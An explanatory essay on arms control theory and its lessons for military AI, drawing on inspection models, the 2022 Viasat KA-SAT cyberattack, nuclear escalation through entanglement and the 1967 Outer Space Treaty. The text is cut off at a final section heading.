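# Arms control for AI: what the record in space and cyberspace shows

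## What arms control does and why dual-use technology makes it harder

Arms control is restraint between rival states on having, testing, deploying or using weapons, meant to lower the risk, damage or cost of war. States may agree to it in writing or simply practise it. The best-known form is a treaty that caps the number of missiles on each side, but arms control also includes inspections, hotlines and unwritten rules against certain actions. Most of the technology involved is dual-use, meaning it has both military and peaceful uses. A rocket can carry a satellite or a warhead, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb. AI is a recent example of dual-use technology. Satellites and computer networks are earlier ones, and far fewer agreements cover them than cover nuclear missiles.

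The standard definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. Michael Krepon reprinted the key passage in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Schelling and Halperin held that even military enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of competing in arms, and limiting the violence if war comes.

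Arms control does not require fewer weapons. Jervis shows why in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, using the example of surprise attack, which most worried the early theorists. If striking first would bring a large advantage, a state that wants peace may still attack because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Two such states are both safer once neither can destroy the other's missiles on the ground, even if each has to spend money on silos to protect them.

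Governments also negotiate arms control for less cooperative reasons. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer lists disarmament and advantage alongside stability as purposes of arms control, and argues that successful agreements served several purposes at once. Péczeli's *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (2024) likewise notes that great powers have often used agreements to preserve a lead.

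### The tools

A legal limit is a binding promise about the weapons themselves. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the great naval powers accepted ceilings on the tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether a party keeps such a promise. A state can do some of this from outside with its own satellites and other sensors, which negotiators call national technical means. The rest requires cooperation, as when inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit civilian nuclear plants under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to check that nobody is diverting material to bombs.

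A confidence-building measure is meant to keep states from misreading each other's actions, without changing their forces. One of Péczeli's examples is giving advance notice of missile tests and space launches, whose preparations could be mistaken for the start of an attack during a crisis. A norm is a shared expectation of how states should behave, usually without legal force. The United States tried to spread one in 2023 when it declared that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

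Export controls restrict what a country's firms may sell abroad. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) suggest controls on AI chips and the equipment that makes them. Export controls fit Schelling and Halperin's definition badly, because a state can impose them on a rival without the rival's agreement. After the Cold War, governments used them mainly to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Péczeli writes that since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, governments have increasingly seen export controls as a way to hold back an adversary's technology.

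For Péczeli, the most important choice is between legally binding agreements and informal measures. A binding agreement gives states a framework for sharing sensitive data, admitting inspectors and settling disputes, but it takes a long time to negotiate and ratify and is hard to adapt afterwards. Informal measures are quicker and more flexible, but they usually lack verification, and a state can drop them when circumstances change. One binding agreement, the New START treaty on US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It was the last binding transparency framework for those forces, according to *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026).

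### Why states refuse inspections

Arms control is surprisingly rare. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, roughly 2.2% of world output. Two rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce and save the money they would have spent on the race. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why rivals seldom do this.

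Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare because inspections reveal too much. Inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn things that would help their side attack the base. Fear of secret cheating is the more obvious explanation, but Coe and Vaynman think it can't be enough, because a state can remove that fear by letting the other side in to look.

They put the argument into a model with two states. One of them may arm in secret. The other watches, and offers a better settlement of their disputes for as long as it sees no cheating. Each round of secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everyone finds out. If it fails, the watching state still detects the attempt with probability τ. Cheating therefore comes to light in any one round with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). To take invented figures, if λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.2, that probability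 is 28%; with τ at 0.8 it is 82%. A deal that relies on outside monitoring alone is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both states from racing or fighting, *G* is how much better off a cheating state would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and δ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

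If outside monitoring is too weak to meet this condition, the arming state can raise τ by opening its territory. But openness also improves the watching state's chances in a war. Coe and Vaynman show that without this effect, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat and however slow the response, because with enough access the watching state would almost certainly catch any violation. Because of this effect, τ has both a floor, below which the arming state gains by cheating, and a ceiling, above which the watching state gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If the floor is higher than the ceiling, no level of inspection can sustain a deal.

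Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit battleships without inspections because the ships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to allow inspections, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it did not want France to find out.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, and it continued to do so even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. Almost all the obstructed visits were to places that mattered for Saddam Hussein's safety, such as his palaces and the offices of the service that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. American officials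 took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces shows how the trade-off can be eased. In early talks on banning these land-based missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. Both governments could accept its later proposal for access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others.

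Jervis explains this success differently, attributing the arms control breakthroughs of the Gorbachev years mainly to political change inside the Soviet Union and less to technology or ingenuity. The two accounts overlap, since Coe and Vaynman also report that Soviet leaders came to think their military had exaggerated the danger of inspections. But better sensors cannot produce that kind of change in a government's thinking. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully work on how to enforce it.

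Deciding how much monitoring is enough is also partly a political question. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the early 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests, in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, rather than a seismologist's estimate. The treaty that the parties signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

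Coe and Vaynman describe some conditions that should ease the trade-off. A trusted third party could do the inspecting and report only whether a state complies, though Iraq's experience suggests how that can go wrong. Open societies have less to lose from letting inspectors in. Better sensors can let a state see more from outside, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) cautions that technologies such as small satellites and AI may help with espionage as much as with checking compliance. In that case, the transparency gained from more monitoring comes with a greater loss of security.

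### Which technologies are hardest to limit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties determine which technologies make this trade-off worse.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- physical properties, such as the heavy guns and armour that set a battleship apart from a freighter
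- the development pathway, meaning how far military and civilian versions share equipment and manufacturing methods
- doctrine and deployment, that is, whether armed forces keep and use the technology in visibly different ways
- the speed of conversion from civilian to military use

The harder it is to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, the more monitoring a state needs to detect a violation.

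Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use a technology. A technology tends to be more integrated if it performs many tasks and has a low marginal cost. Greater integration increases disclosure, the damage an inspection can do by revealing secrets. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns very little about a country's tanks, but inspectors who examine one type of military drone may learn the weak points of others, and will probably see other equipment in the same hangar. Even a visit to a civilian drone factory can reveal trade secrets and how many military drones a country could build in wartime.

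The two properties give four combinations. Technology that is easy to distinguish and niche should be the easiest to limit, because violations are visible and inspections reveal little sensitive information. If it is hard to distinguish but niche, states will need intrusive inspections but can accept them. If it is easy to distinguish but in wide use, inspections become risky, though states can often manage without them or confine them to certain places and dates. Arms control will probably fail when technology is both hard to distinguish and in wide use, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. From outside, a violation looks like ordinary business, and any inspection close enough to tell the difference would reveal too much.

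To test these predictions, they tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. Most earlier work selected a few cases. They checked their list against the full text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. The final list had 24 technologies and 29 episodes, because some technologies changed over time and were counted more than once. For each episode, they coded both properties as high or low, then looked at whether states reached an agreement, what monitoring it included and what worried the negotiators.

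| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, niche | 2 | Space technology 1957–1970; long-range rockets from 1970 | Agreements in both |
| Hard to distinguish, niche | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology; biotechnology before 1953; long-range rockets before 1970; early firearms; hypersonic vehicles | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; none on the rest |
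| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery, armoured vehicles | Limits in many cases, eight of them with no cooperative monitoring |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use (the dead zone) | 5 | Cyber weapons; drones from 2006; motor vehicles; biotechnology from 1953; space technology from 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has no standing system of verification. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their argument, saying that verification problems left the agreement badly flawed. This reading is generous, because they expected no agreement and one exists. Daley illustrates the technical difficulty of verification with a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, but adds that later efforts to agree on verification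 also broke down over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

The numbers are small at both extremes, and the coding depends on the judgement of the researchers who proposed the theory. The lack of an agreement can also mean either that inspections would have revealed too much or that nobody stood to gain from a limit. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge this ambiguity for technologies they left off their list, such as electricity and microprocessors. Their better evidence comes from archival records in which officials wrote down what was holding them back.

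### How rockets became easier to limit and space harder

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch facilities. But according to a 1962 US intelligence estimate, the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and sites, so finding a rocket did not show what it was for. The United States asked to inspect both missile and space-launch facilities, but the Soviet Union refused and the talks failed.

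By the early 1970s, space launchers and missiles differed enough that American analysts could easily tell them apart in a 1971 estimate. Launchers had become larger to lift heavier loads, still used liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites with a lot of equipment around them, while missiles had moved into hardened underground silos. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of that decade, the United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed with the Soviet Union on limits that each side could check with its own satellites.

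Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe disagree in another paper. They accept that satellites helped with monitoring, but point out that the 1971 estimate focused on visible differences between the rockets and their launch sites. Judging by the documents they quote, their explanation is more convincing. It also explains why the Americans could drop their demand to inspect space-launch sites. Better pictures would not have made that possible if the rockets had looked identical.

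Rockets were never in the dead zone. They were always expensive and had few uses, so disclosure was a modest worry, and once detection became easy they moved into the most favourable group. Space technology moved further, in the opposite direction. Early satellites had only a few tasks, and the military ones looked and behaved differently from the scientific ones. A 1966 US report on possible Soviet bombs in orbit concluded that such a programme would be extremely difficult to conceal.

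The superpowers then developed space stations and spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Over the same years, conventional forces began to rely on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies began using them for shipping and surveying. In 1978 the superpowers began talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, but they reached no agreement. By then, military uses of space technology had become hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology was becoming widely used.

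### Regulating behaviour instead of capabilities

For technology in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe advise governments to manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. States would agree on which uses of the technology to ban and watch for the effects of those uses, without having to open factories to inspectors or hand over source code. But a state could respond only after the damage was done.

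Péczeli gives similar advice and offers an example: a promise between nuclear powers not to mount cyber operations against each other's nuclear forces or the systems that command them. Such a promise would be difficult to verify, as Péczeli concedes, and states would have to back it with the threat of a response in kind. A rule about behaviour spares states from having to find hidden weapons, but responding to a breach in cyberspace requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out an operation, with enough evidence to act on.

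### Where AI fits

People compare AI with nuclear weapons because the military stakes may be very high and because rivals developed much of the practice of verification for nuclear arms. Daley adds a physical similarity: training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building that uses a lot of power, which gives monitors something to look for. Yet Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that it was vulnerable to the other, and a state that expects a lasting lead in AI has no such reason for restraint. AI also has much broader uses than nuclear technology, which makes it more like satellites and computer networks. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, treats AI, space and cyber capabilities together because all three are part of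 civilian life and serve both military and civilian purposes. Private companies also hold much of the expertise in AI, as Persi Paoli and colleagues stress, so governments cannot agree on controls among themselves as easily as they could with missiles. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, though they class it as an enabling technology, a category they excluded from their data.

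## The 2022 attack on the Viasat satellite network

On 24 February 2022, as Russian forces invaded Ukraine, hackers knocked out tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, the American company Viasat's satellite internet service for Europe and parts of the Middle East. The attack combined space systems and cyber weapons, and shows how the two together complicate security. Vaynman and Volpe place both technologies in the dead zone.

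### How the attack unfolded

KA-SAT customers use a dish and a modem to exchange signals with a satellite high above the equator. The attackers targeted the system that operators on the ground use to manage the modems remotely. On 23 February they tried to log in to a virtual private network (VPN) that administrators used to reach servers in northern Italy. After several failures they found a credential that worked, according to *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*, CyberScoop's account of a 2023 conference talk by Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca. At the time of the talk, Viasat still did not know how they had obtained it.

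Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that at 03:02 UTC staff detected hostile traffic from modems in Ukraine. The traffic made it hard for other modems to stay online. In the 45 minutes from about 04:15, large numbers of modems across much of Europe dropped off the network. The attackers had sent many modems at once management commands that overwrote data the modems needed to connect. A factory reset could restore a modem, but many customers needed a new one, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March.

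Colaluca said that 40,000 to 45,000 of the network's 110,000 to 120,000 modems were disabled. The EU's cybersecurity agency had earlier reported at least 27,000, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal reference work from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre. Several thousand of the affected customers were in Ukraine, and tens of thousands were elsewhere in Europe.

Enercon, a German manufacturer, lost its remote link to 5,800 wind turbines with a total capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, but the turbines kept running. By 19 April the company had reconnected over 95% of them, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022).

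The military effect is less certain. In March 2022 the Ukrainian cybersecurity official Victor Zhora spoke of a "really huge loss in communications", and many people took this to mean that the army had lost contact with its units. Zhora later denied this in an interview for Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, saying that the army mainly used landlines and had satellite links as a backup. Critics replied that landlines do not reach front-line soldiers, who would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. According to a Carnegie Endowment study of Russia's wartime cyber operations, it is plausible but unconfirmed that the attack made front-line communications worse.

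### Why the attack was hard to classify and answer

The attackers hit a part of the network meant for consumers, and Viasat's directly managed government customers kept their service. But Ukrainian military and police units also used KA-SAT, according to contracts reviewed by Reuters (Gulf Today, *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine*, 2022). A household and an army unit could have the same kind of modem on the same network. A promise to spare civilian satellites would therefore have left room for argument about whether it covered KA-SAT. The same problem arose with Starlink, the commercial satellite service that Elon Musk's company SpaceX supplied to Ukraine as a replacement, because Ukrainian forces used it to direct drone strikes. Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023), who reconstructed the attack for a European database of cyber incidents, ask whether such services become legitimate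 military targets.

Most of the disabled modems were outside Ukraine, in countries that were not fighting Russia. Kerttunen and colleagues think this damage may have been unintentional. Colaluca's account complicates that reading a little, because the attackers later showed they could be selective by singling out particular modems to keep offline. Whatever the intention, the damage gave other governments their own grievance. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) reported the view that the effect on the wind turbines had given the EU a pretext to react.

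Private ownership made it harder to know who depended on the network and who was responsible for protecting it. Viasat had completed its purchase of KA-SAT from the French company Eutelsat in 2021, but Eutelsat's Italian subsidiary Skylogic still ran the ground network, and independent distributors sold the service. Viasat did not know that a large wind farm relied on the network, Colaluca said in the talk, which The Record also covered in *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. Foreign intelligence services that Colaluca had never dealt with were soon asking for hourly updates. Viasat handled its customers and partners, while the US National Security Agency (NSA) dealt with governments. The NSA had expected attacks on defence contractors, but not on a satellite internet provider.

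Western governments did not formally attribute the attack to Russia until 10 May, 75 days after it happened. Ukrainian officials had blamed Russian hackers much earlier, but in March a White House official still did not, according to Nextgov's *US and Allies Attribute Attack on U.S. Satellite Provider in Ukraine* (2022). At the end of that month the security company SentinelOne reported, with medium confidence, similarities between the malware and an earlier program that US agencies had linked to Russian military intelligence. The UK government's formal statement, *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*, called Russian responsibility "almost certain" and said the main target was probably the Ukrainian military. Blinken (2022), in *Attribution of Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine*, said on behalf of the United States that Russia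 had aimed to disrupt Ukrainian command and control. The EU attributed a cyberattack to the Russian state for the first time, according to Agence Europe's *EU condemns Russian attack on Ukrainian satellites on 24 February* (2022). Russia denies carrying out any offensive cyber operations.

Sources disagree even on the order of events. Britain and the EU said the attack began an hour before the invasion, whereas Kerttunen and colleagues put the first missile strikes at 02:00 UTC, an hour before Viasat detected the hostile traffic. Attribution took 75 days, which was fast enough for sanctions, which followed within the week, but would be far too slow for leaders deciding how to respond during a crisis.

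Whether this was an attack on a satellite depends on the definition. Viasat found no sign that the attackers had touched the satellite itself. But customers lost service, which is much of what an anti-satellite weapon is meant to achieve, and the attack left none of the debris that a destructive missile test can leave in orbit. The European Space Policy Institute (ESPI), in *The war in Ukraine from a space cybersecurity perspective* (2022), cites the Tallinn Manual, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. The manual distinguishes cyber operations that have effects in outer space from those that only use satellites to relay data. The KA-SAT attack probably belongs to the second kind, because the damage was on the ground, so a treaty against damaging satellites might not cover it.

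### When a limited attack looks like preparation for a nuclear one

KA-SAT had no known nuclear role. Attacks on some other satellites could be much more dangerous, because nuclear and conventional forces both rely on them and an attack on one would also affect the other. Sharing systems in this way is called entanglement, and Acton (2018) argues in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that it could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one without either side intending it.

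American early-warning satellites are the main example. They watch for missile launches, and US missile defences use their data. In a conventional war, Russia or China would have strong reasons to attack the warning system. Even a limited attack could weaken the United States' ability to detect a nuclear strike. American leaders might conclude that such a strike was about to follow, which Acton calls a "misinterpreted warning". They might respond with nuclear threats, or possibly with nuclear weapons, since US policy explicitly leaves open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on these systems.

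This can happen without the United States fearing the loss of its whole arsenal, so Acton separates it from the older worry about crisis instability, in which a state uses its weapons early because it expects to lose them. Acton describes a third mechanism, the "damage-limitation window". The United States plans to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, partly by destroying enemy weapons before they are launched. If it thought it was about to lose the warning and communication systems this requires, it might feel pressure to act while it still could. In a later preface, Acton stresses that such operations would almost certainly fail against Russia or China, but that leaders might not understand this and might be reluctant to give up the option.

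Once the United States retires older systems, it will have only six satellites for detecting a nuclear attack and four for communicating with nuclear forces, according to an article in War on the Rocks. One remedy is to spread the work over many more satellites. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman of the US Space Force asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if there were 400. Péczeli suggests that the major powers agree to keep their satellites a minimum distance from each other's high-altitude ones, which would give some warning of an attack in orbit. Neither idea does much about an attack like the one on KA-SAT, where access to a single management network was enough to disable modems across a continent.

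### Telling espionage from sabotage

The KA-SAT intruders spent a few hours on management servers that showed, among other things, how many modems were online. A defender who found them then could not easily have known whether they meant to collect information or disable the network.

Most cyberattacks need this sort of preparation. The attacker has to get into the system and learn how it works, and often has to leave software there for later use. A spy does many of the same things. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of the risks in a US–China crisis, describes two ways this could lead to escalation. A state might strike first because it correctly recognises preparations for an attack, or because it mistakes espionage for them.

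Better forensics would help only partly. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, points out that analysts need time to determine what malware can do, and a crisis may move faster. Even if they quickly prove that the malware can only spy, the intruder could use the same weakness in the network to install destructive malware. The victim cannot rule this out until it has found and fixed the weakness. Nuclear powers also have especially strong reasons to watch each other's forces during a crisis, when a mistake about the purpose of an intrusion would be most dangerous.

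Acton adds that malware meant for conventional forces could accidentally spread into nuclear systems, or a state could wrongly blame its opponent for someone else's operation. A government that already expects an attack might blame an ordinary malfunction on hackers. Some evidence suggests that governments have such fears. The scholars Tong Zhao and Li Bin report that Chinese analysts are acutely aware that hackers might get into China's nuclear command systems. Russian experts have disagreed in public. Some call their country's systems isolated and well protected, while another calls cyber weapons probably the most dangerous new threat to them.

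### How often cyber operations escalate

These arguments are about what could happen, but in practice cyber operations seem to have rarely made crises worse. *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, a book by Lonergan and a co-author, offers some reasons. Because operations are secret and deniable, a government can delay its response or choose not to respond. Access to a rival's network is also valuable for intelligence, and leaders may not want to lose it by launching an attack.

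The war in Ukraine mostly supports this view. The Carnegie Endowment study found that Russia's disruptive cyberattacks may have modestly helped its initial invasion, but they did negligible damage after that, and their number fell sharply within weeks. The governments that blamed Russia for the Viasat attack responded with condemnation, sanctions and help for Ukraine's communications. Kerttunen and colleagues suggest that the attackers may have kept the damage reversible to reduce the risk of escalation, though this is a guess about their motives.

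Attacks on the space industry have also become common. In Via Satellite's *Trawling Hacker Forums Uncovers Crucial Information on Space Cyber Attacks*, a researcher who searched hacker groups' Telegram messages reports 124 operations related to the war in Ukraine, against 57 organisations. The Jerusalem Post reported a count of 237 for the war that began in Israel and Gaza in October 2023. These totals show how often hackers target the industry, but they are little help in judging how dangerous any one operation was.

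Ukraine is an imperfect test of whether such attacks cause escalation, because Russia was already invading the country. The reaction of NATO members is better evidence, because they suffered damage and did not escalate. But they had weeks to investigate, while leaders who thought someone was disabling their nuclear warning system might have only minutes.

Lonergan also makes an exception for nuclear command and control, so the disagreement with Acton is narrower than it seems. Both accept that entanglement could cause accidental escalation, but how likely this is remains unclear. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on wargames, notes that researchers largely agree that cyber operations create dangerous incentives for nuclear use, but cannot yet say which routes to nuclear use are most likely or how leaders would see the threat in a crisis. With no real case of a cyberattack leading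 to nuclear use, the rarity of escalation in other settings can't settle the question.

### Similar concerns about military AI

Researchers expect military AI to create some of the same complications. In the Arms Control Association report *Arms Control Tomorrow*, Bugos (2023) warns that AI and five other military technologies could make it harder to judge what an adversary is doing and why, and could bring in new actors whose behaviour is hard to predict. The first concern resembles the difficulty of telling espionage from sabotage, and the second resembles the role that Viasat and SpaceX played in Ukraine.

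Bugos's other concerns are less related to the Viasat case. Faster operations could leave leaders little time to decide, and more sensors could give them more information than they can absorb. Leaders might then let AI systems process the information, recommend a response and perhaps carry it out, with little effective human oversight. Competition to get these systems first could also contribute to an arms race.

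The evidence for this is mostly expert judgement. Bugos drew on five online workshops in 2021 and 2022, each with 12 to 20 former officials, policy specialists and technical experts. Workshops are a reasonable way to identify risks, but they can't show how often those risks would occur. Bugos's report also covers several technologies, which makes it hard to tell how much of the danger comes from AI.

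Péczeli also argues that as armed forces depend more on central networks and digital information, their opponents have more reason to attack those networks. She draws on the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, who used historical examples to argue that technological revolutions are more likely to lead to war when they create weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. The Viasat attack partly fits this argument. Ukraine's satellite links were a tempting target, but losing them did limited harm because the army had landlines. By the same reasoning, the danger from military AI would depend partly on whether forces could still operate without it.

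Bugos also notes that the technologies could make conflicts more stable, for example by improving intelligence or helping systems keep working when communications fail.

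## The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and the protection of spy satellites

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but gives nobody the right to inspect a satellite. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence to check on each other. Much of it came from spy satellites, and in 1972 the two governments promised not to interfere with them. Both arrangements are now under strain. The New START treaty, which also protected spy satellites, expired in February 2026. In November, German media reported that Russia might soon launch a nuclear-armed satellite.

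### From a UN resolution to a treaty

In 1960, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed keeping nuclear weapons out of space, provided that the United Nations could verify the ban. In an early *Working Paper* that the State Department has since published, American officials linked the ban to advance notice of launches and inspection of launch sites.

The danger became obvious in July 1962, when the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) reports that the explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites in orbit. That year a secret committee of American officials unanimously advised President John F. Kennedy against seeking a ban. They did not think the United States could detect a nuclear weapon in orbit. They also feared that inspections would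 expose the American spy satellite programme, which was so secret that the government did not acknowledge the agency running it until 1992.

Kennedy overruled them. He questioned whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every case, and asked what it could detect with its own systems. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow was wary of inspections too. Garthoff said the United States would not ask for any, and the Soviet foreign minister soon publicly proposed a ban. In October the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, which recorded both countries' intention to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit.

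The resolution was not legally binding, but the treaty turned its wording into an obligation. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By 2025 it had 117 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

### What the treaty forbids and allows

Under Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, states may not "place in orbit around the earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction, install such weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or station them anywhere else in space. Cotterell (2026) points out in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* that a nuclear weapon in orbit breaks this rule even if nobody sets it off. Setting it off would also violate the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The Outer Space Treaty also bans military bases,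 manoeuvres and tests of any weapon on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

Article IV does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, or weapons on the ground that can hit satellites. It also allows ballistic missiles to pass through space on the way to their targets, even with nuclear warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, some analysts think the treaty's many references to peaceful purposes could rule out all weapons in space. States have not acted on that reading. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026) recounts that the Soviet Union, and then Russia, had a conventional satellite interceptor in operation between 1978 and 1993.

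Article XII lets states visit each other's installations on the Moon by arrangement, but no similar right applies to satellites orbiting the Earth, and neither superpower proposed one. American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement, according to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, which draws on archives from the Johnson administration.

### Why the superpowers did without inspections

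Orbital bombs were a poor weapon compared with missiles. In July 1963, American intelligence agencies concluded in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963) that the Soviet Union could put one or a few nuclear weapons in orbit at any time, but that its existing missiles could deliver comparable warheads more accurately and reliably. They estimated that an orbital warhead would typically miss by 5 to 10 nautical miles, even after a series of tests. A satellite in low orbit might stay up for only a week or so, and if controllers lost contact with it, it would come down at an unpredictable place.

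Orbiting weapons would also have been expensive. The agencies estimated that a force of five to ten would cost about $1 billion to set up and $500 million to $1 billion a year to maintain. At the time, the Soviet Union was spending $6 billion to $6.5 billion a year on all its long-range bombers, missiles and missile submarines. The agencies thought Soviet leaders might still orbit a bomb to impress or frighten other countries, but put the chance at less than even. Each side therefore gave up little by agreeing to a ban.

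Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had deployed a nuclear weapon in orbit, so neither had to give one up. An American policy paper from the 1960s, in the State Department's published records, recommended keeping weapons of mass destruction out of space as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The two governments could later put this tacit restraint in writing.

Declassified assessments that Vaynman and Volpe cite show that officials were also confident that American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from armed ones. In one draft recommendation on a space ban, officials described the country's means of doing so as "substantial". Vaynman and Volpe take this as evidence for their theory, since space technology was then easy to distinguish and had few uses.

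Archival documents in The Space Review show that this confidence had limits. A February 1967 memo warned that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify, and another from that month admitted that a few nuclear weapons could reach orbit unnoticed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had accepted the treaty while protesting that the United States could not verify it. The Air Force had planned a spacecraft to inspect satellites at close range, possibly with detectors for nuclear material, but Porteous notes that it lost its funding and never flew.

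In the 1966 report on possible Soviet bombs in orbit, administration officials reasoned that a single bomb would not upset the strategic balance, and that a useful system would need too many weapons and too much support to hide. The 1963 estimate had already predicted that tests would be visible at least a year or two before an accurate system was ready. American officials accepted the treaty knowing that they might miss an isolated violation, because they expected to detect any that mattered militarily.

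### The Soviet fractional orbital system

The treaty had been in force for less than a month when US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was testing what he called a Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (Pentagon transcript, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967). American trackers had followed eleven launches since September 1966, according to Time's *The Space Bomb*. The system was meant to put a warhead of two to three megatons into a low orbit over the southern hemisphere, then slow it with a small rocket so that it fell on its target. American warning radars faced north, where ordinary missiles would come from.

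McNamara gave three reasons why the tests did not violate the treaty: the vehicles carried no warhead, they came down before completing an orbit, and the treaty did not ban development. The second reason is the weakest, because Article IV contains nothing about completing an orbit. State Department officials made this objection internally but were overruled. The department later held that even a test with a live warhead would be legal, since the ban was aimed at weapons stationed in orbit more permanently.

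The Space Review attributes this reading mainly to politics. Johnson needed Soviet cooperation to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mattered more to him than a weapon of doubtful value. Stein adds that the Soviet system was too inaccurate to threaten American nuclear forces. The Soviet Union declared it operational in 1968 and dismantled it in 1983.

The interpretation persisted after the Soviet weapon was gone. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a new missile, Sarmat, with a video that showed it taking the longer route around the Earth to its target. The State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but did not mention the Outer Space Treaty. Russia tested Sarmat in May 2026, and Stein reports that China has also tested an orbital bombardment system. By overlooking the Soviet tests, the United States preserved the Outer Space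 Treaty, but made it hard to object to any weapon that is kept on the ground and enters orbit only when fired.

### Cosmos 2553 and the reports about Sputnik-S

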